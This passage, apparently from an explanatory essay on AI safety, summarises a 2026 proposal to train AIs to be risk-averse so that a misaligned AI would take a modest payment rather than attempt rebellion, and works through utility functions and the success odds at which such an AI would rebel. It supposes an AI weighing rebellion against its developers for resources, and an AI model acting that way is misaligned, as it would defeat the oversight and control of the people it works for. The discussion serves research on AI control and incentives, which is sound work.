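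*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests a broader trait, risk aversion, that might restrain even an AI whose ambitions developers can't cheaply satisfy. Developers would train the AI to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that it would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. A misaligned AI with this trait might prefer a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

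How well this works depends on how quickly the value of additional resources falls. Consider two AIs that would both take the $40. One has a utility equal to the square root of the number of dollars it controls, and the other has a utility that rises towards a ceiling:

u = 1 − e^(−dollars ÷ 100)

Suppose developers pay each AI $40 to cooperate, and a successful rebellion would win it $40 billion. The square-root AI would rebel if its chance of success were better than about 1 in 32,000. The AI with the ceiling would need a chance of about 33%, however large the prize. Paying it $300 instead would raise that to about 95%. Developers who saw an AI take the $40 couldn't tell from that choice which kind it was.
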